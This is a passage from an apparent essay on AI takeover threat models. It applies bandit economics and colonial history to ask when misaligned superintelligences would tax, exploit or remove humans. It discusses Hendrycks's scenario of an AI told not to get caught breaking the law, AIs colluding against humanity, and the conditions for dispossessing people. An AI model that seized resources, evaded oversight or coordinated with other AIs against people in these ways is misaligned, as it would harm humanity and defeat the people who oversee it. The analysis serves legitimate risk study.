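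If stealing brings in 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 a year after that, and taxing brings in 40 every year, taxing is worth at least as much as stealing only when the yearly discount factor, d, is at least two-thirds. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes today and stealing is worth 190. At d = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

Thompson expects d to be high, because a digital mind has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near term. Such an AI might be less inclined to seek power, but if it gained power, it would behave more like a roving bandit.

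An AI that expects to exist for a long time can still have a low d. Clark's whale owner had no rivals and could live as long as he liked, but he still killed every whale if his money grew fast enough elsewhere. An AI that could double its machines every year by investing zinc now would count next year's zinc as worth half as much as this year's, however long it expected to exist, so in the example it would steal. AIs would probably grow fastest early on, when they still depended on Earth.

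King Leopold had sole control of the Congo but still behaved like a roving bandit, because he expected plantation rubber to end his profits within a few years.

### Moving to a rival, or refusing to produce

Thompson thinks people do better when several superintelligences each control a territory and people can move between them. The AI's choice has the same form as before, except that a theft now reduces its later income because people leave and take some of their mining capacity to a rival. An AI with a high enough d therefore takes only as much as it can without making people leave.

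People have escaped harsh rulers by moving to a rival power's territory. In the early twentieth century, many left French West Africa for the neighbouring British Gold Coast, partly to avoid forced labour and conscription. They could do so because cocoa farmers there wanted workers. People who fled Leopold's rubber collectors into the French Congo were less lucky, because from 1899 France gave much of that colony to companies modelled on Leopold's.

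Moving to a rival protects people only if the rivals want newcomers and have not agreed to treat them equally badly. People also cannot take their land with them. An AI that wanted their labour would lose something when they left, but one that wanted their land would not.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that meets people only once and so has no future income to protect. He adapts it from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where armed traders from the coast could easily have robbed villages in the interior. The villagers kept little worth stealing, so traders paid them in advance and collected ivory, wax or rubber later.

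In Thompson's version, people first choose whether to mine a surplus. The AI would steal any surplus, so they mine only what they need. The AI can then take the little they have, ignore them and get what it wants elsewhere, or pay now for zinc that they will mine later. If the purchase is worth E and the alternative is worth I, the AI pays in advance when its discount factor, d, is at least I/E. With E at 60 and I at 45, d must be at least 0.75. If the AI can get 60 elsewhere, it never pays, and it leaves people alone in poverty.

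| Situation | What people can threaten | When the AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Fines, or cutting off its power and computing | Punishing a theft costs people less than the theft |
| Several AIs, and people can move | Leaving for a rival | d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) |
| One AI, and no escape | Producing less in future | d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) |
| One encounter | Producing only enough to live on | Pays in advance if d ≥ I/E, otherwise ignores them |

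In the one-encounter case, the AI cannot force people to work, but Leopold's soldiers did force people to work, in roughly the region where Leeson's traders had paid in advance. Thompson considers slavery in his conclusion and argues that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate people because that raises their output. But this applies only to an owner with a lasting stake.

### If machines can do the work

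Every case in which Thompson has people trade or pay tax depends on the AI wanting something they produce and being unable to get it more cheaply. He defends this in a footnote using comparative advantage. An AI might be better at mining zinc than people, but its computing power would be worth more on harder problems such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people.

This would be a good reason if mining took up much of a superintelligence's attention. But a mine mostly needs machines and some modest software, and an AI could build as many of both as it had materials for. Suppose that after removing the people it could get R tonnes a year from the same ground with its own machines. R then takes the place of s, and taxing wins only if

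T ≥ (1 − d)S + dR.

Once R is as large as T, no value of d is high enough to keep the AI from removing the people. In the example, it would remove people who paid 40 tonnes a year in tax if machines could produce 50. The more the AI values the future, the more it gains from removing them, because it would then have the better mine.

Feng had a reason to protect his peasants because he could not replace them, whereas the American government could replace the Sioux with settlers and had little use for what the Sioux produced. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's 1994 article *Raid or Trade?*, which Thompson cites, found that white Americans mostly negotiated for land when local militias had to do the fighting, and used force more often once a standing army could fight for them. The burden of fighting mattered more in that case than any wish to keep Native people productive.

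Thompson concludes that catastrophe can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This follows from the payoffs he assumes. But if machines are cheaper than people, even a patient AI could cause catastrophe when nobody can punish it, and moving to a rival with the same machines doesn't help.

Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see how, since such an AI would not want resources like zinc from them. His models best fit a fairly short period when AIs are already too strong to punish but still have too few robots to do without human workers.

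### Rivals with better things to do

Rivalry might also protect Earth by keeping superintelligences busy elsewhere. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people living alongside misaligned AIs to other species living alongside people. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because that is easier than wiping them out, and hardly ever think about plankton. The post argues that misaligned AIs would most likely treat people in one of these ways, because most relationships in nature don't end in catastrophe, and greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to kill them.

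Counting species in this way makes coexistence look safer than it is. People and plankton rarely compete for the same resources, but people and AIs would at first compete for land, electricity and minerals. The post concedes that indifference has ruined many rainforest species. A better comparison is with animals that lived on good farmland, such as the buffalo that American settlers cleared away.

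*The Limits to AIs*, an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi and the AI system Claude, compares competition for land between AIs and people to a 1934 experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause. Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi expects AIs to win a similar contest by covering land with solar panels. But just as grass survives on mountains above the treeline, though trees usually shade it out lower down, he thinks people could survive where solar panels work badly, such as in cloudy forests and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people.

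Most AIs would eventually move to orbit, where a square metre of solar panel receives 1,360 watts continuously, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. AIs would keep some panels and mines near the equator. A smaller human population would have the temperate and polar regions, with few minerals left to mine.

Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but solar panels produce power in Germany and could produce some in Norway. Bardi's boundary would therefore be a break-even line, like the edge of dry farming on the American plains, and would move as panels became cheaper or good sites ran out. He expects a shortage of minerals to keep AIs on the best sites. It might do so for a while, but AIs could also use reactors, which work as well in Norway as in the Sahara. Even on his assumptions, the people of Cairo and Karachi would probably have to move, since both cities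 lie in the kind of desert he assigns to panels.

If AIs moved into orbit, people might be protected for longer, because AIs that got most of their power there would have less use for Earth's land. But they could come back for it, as whalers came back for minkes, or a rival could take Earth to keep others from using it. Early on, AIs might also fight over Earth as a base, as Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, even if none expected to profit from the land.

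### What restraint costs in a race

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would weed out AIs that held back, including any that developers built to care about people. In his scenario, companies give their AIs goals together with limits, such as "don't break the law", but a less scrupulous company tells its AI not to get caught. That AI usually behaves like the others, but it can break the law when doing so would help, so on average it does better. Other companies copy it or lose business, even if no one wants a selfish AI. Hendrycks adds that AIs could go through many generations in the time people take to raise one child, so selection could work on them very quickly.

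The argument depends on how much caring costs. Suppose two equal AIs reinvest everything they earn, except that one gives up a share f of its income to spare Earth. Its growth is slower by that share, so while its rival doubles n times, it doubles only n(1 − f) times. The rival ends up ahead by a factor of

2^(nf).

If an AI that spares Earth gives up only the sunlight that falls on the planet, it loses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If its growth rate falls by the same fraction, then after 100 doublings it is behind a rival that did not hold back by about 3 parts in 100 million.

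| Share of income given up | Rival's lead after 10 doublings | Rival's lead after 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 times as large | about 10¹⁵ times as large |
| 10% | twice as large | about 1,000 times as large |
| 1% | 7% larger | twice as large |
| Earth's sunlight | 3 parts in a billion | 3 parts in 100 million |

A hundred doublings is a long race, since about 44 would take humanity's present energy use up to the Sun's entire output. A gap of 3 parts in 100 million at the end of it would be far smaller than the differences caused by ordinary luck, so selection against a late decision to spare Earth would be very weak.

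This calculation doesn't cover the early stage, because leaving resources to people then takes a much larger share of an AI's income. Suppose two AIs could each take over 100 factories, and one leaves 50 of them to people. If both then double every year, the restrained AI stays half the size of its rival, even though those 50 factories become smaller and smaller relative to its income.

Being half a rival's size could be fatal in a war. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published the simplest model of a battle between equally good forces in 1916. In it, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so a force of 200 would destroy a force of 100 and have about 173 left. AIs that expected to fight would therefore have a strong reason to take the factories.

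In a war between AIs, an AI that cared about people would give up more than the sunlight it left for them, because it would also have to avoid weapons that might kill people as a side effect. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strong while AIs are building up on Earth, but weak once they have spread well beyond it, unless they are still fighting.

Late restraint is also weak because one AI's restraint does not bind the others. If 20 superintelligences each had an independent 5% chance of wanting Earth enough to take it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Having more of them also makes it more likely that one would defend Earth, as the United States discouraged European powers from annexing Liberia. But a defender might fail, partly because protecting a planet may well be harder than wrecking it.

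### Deals among the strong

In a world with 20 rival superintelligences, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Daniel Kokotajlo drew the same lesson from colonial history in a comment on a post about how easily AIs could coordinate. European countries fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves fairly peacefully. A Native American who trusted the laws that kept peace among Europeans to protect his nation too would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects AIs to cut people out of their deals in the same way, even while competing fiercely with one another.

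He repeated the comment about three years later in *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting. He added that AIs might not be rivals, since they could be copies of one model or have similar training. If they were rivals, he said, each group might recruit human supporters, but people would become less useful as the AIs grew stronger, and the AIs would eventually drop them.

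Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally unite against people. Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which never organised against humans. Hanson replied that horses had not built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary Atlantis, an ancient empire protected by sea cliffs that nobody can storm. It admits Europeans as servants, craftsmen and traders but forbids its own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run the economy. He thinks the Atlanteans would have lost control long before then.

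This case is invented, so it shows only what Kokotajlo finds plausible, but something similar happened in Hawaii. In the nineteenth century its kings appointed Americans and Europeans as ministers, and foreigners came to own most of the sugar plantations. Hawaiians were free to learn everything the foreigners knew, but in 1893 a group of these foreigners overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines stood by in Honolulu. The United States annexed the islands five years later.

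Rival superintelligences might also make deals with each other. Companies can cooperate by trading, which requires bargaining and enforcement, or by merging, which creates managers who pursue their own interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could build a third to pursue what both of them wanted. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they might not even need to talk. Two criminals who know each other well enough can each guess which alibi the other will give, and superintelligences could predict one another far better. People would be left out because they could not make such predictions.

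*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* gives reasons to doubt this. An AI may have no neat list of goals that it could combine with another's. AIs may learn only about as much from reading each other's code as people would from each other's brain scans. Present AI systems are largely unreadable even to their developers, so this objection is strong for now. Superintelligences might overcome it, but probably not before the early stage.

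Rivals can divide up a weaker party's land without perfect trust. The Berlin delegates were rivals with ordinary human abilities, and most of their governments' later boundary agreements held. In 1900, eight countries that distrusted one another sent troops to Beijing against the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, and then made China pay a huge indemnity. But they did not divide China, partly because none wanted the others to get the best pieces.

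Some colonial evidence also points the other way. France and Russia sold Ethiopia rifles because they wanted Italy to fail. Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of Native allies. His main ally, the city of Tlaxcala, kept its own government under Spanish rule for centuries. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* predicts that AIs will cooperate more with each other than with people, but notes that cats get food and medical care from humans even though they can't negotiate as equals.

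### How far the colonial comparison goes

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, calls the conquests suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI. The conquests are good evidence that a small, better-organised group can take control of a large society and that rivals can cooperate against a third party, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens afterwards.

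European colonisers usually wanted taxes, workers or trade from the people they ruled, so they had some reason to keep them alive. AIs with enough robots would have no such reason. Colonised people could also learn their rulers' languages, laws and weapons, and within a century most of Africa had regained its independence. People could not catch up with a superintelligence in this way. Some Europeans, such as Roger Casement in the Congo, sided with the conquered because they could recognise suffering like their own, but an AI might not recognise human suffering in that way.

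Colonised peoples such as the Sioux and the Aztecs had no say in what kind of Europeans arrived. Humans today are better placed in this respect, because they are building the AIs, can still change them or switch them off, and have time to decide what the first powerful ones will be like.

### An Antarctic treaty for Earth

A pact to leave Earth alone would resemble the Antarctic Treaty. The superintelligences might be few enough to bargain directly. They could check compliance without reading each other's code, because a new mine or a field of solar panels is easy to see from orbit. Late in the race, none of them would gain much from breaking the pact. A rule like the treaty's Article IV, under which occupying Earth would give no AI a right to it, would also remove one reason to take it first.

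Governments protected Antarctica while it was worth little to them, but Earth would be most valuable to AIs early on. AIs would therefore be most willing to sign a pact protecting it only after the period when people most needed one. Inspection would also help less against an attack that takes hours than against a base that takes years to build.

A pact might still work if the AIs agreed to it before any of them knew which would be strongest, and if it had no expiry date. The krill rule had one, and it lapsed when China and Russia refused to renew it.

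Governments could secure people's inclusion in such a pact while they still controlled the data centres and power stations that AIs depended on, by making their cooperation conditional on it. Later, people would need a sponsor among the AIs, one that cared about them or wanted Earth as neutral ground. Penguins had no part in the talks on Antarctic mining and relied on campaigners, and then on the Australian and French prime ministers, to defend them. Siam had no part in the 1896 agreement that protected its central valley but not its outlying provinces. The Sioux signed a treaty, but it protected them only until the United States wanted the Black Hills.

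A pact could also fail without bad faith towards people. Torges (2021) warns in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between AIs could break down disastrously even if each AI were loyal to its owners. The Berlin delegates had allowed the Congo basin, which they defined broadly enough to include German East Africa, to stay neutral in a European war if both sides agreed. Britain and France did not agree in 1914. In the East African campaign that followed, roughly 100,000 African porters died in British service alone, most from disease and exhaustion.
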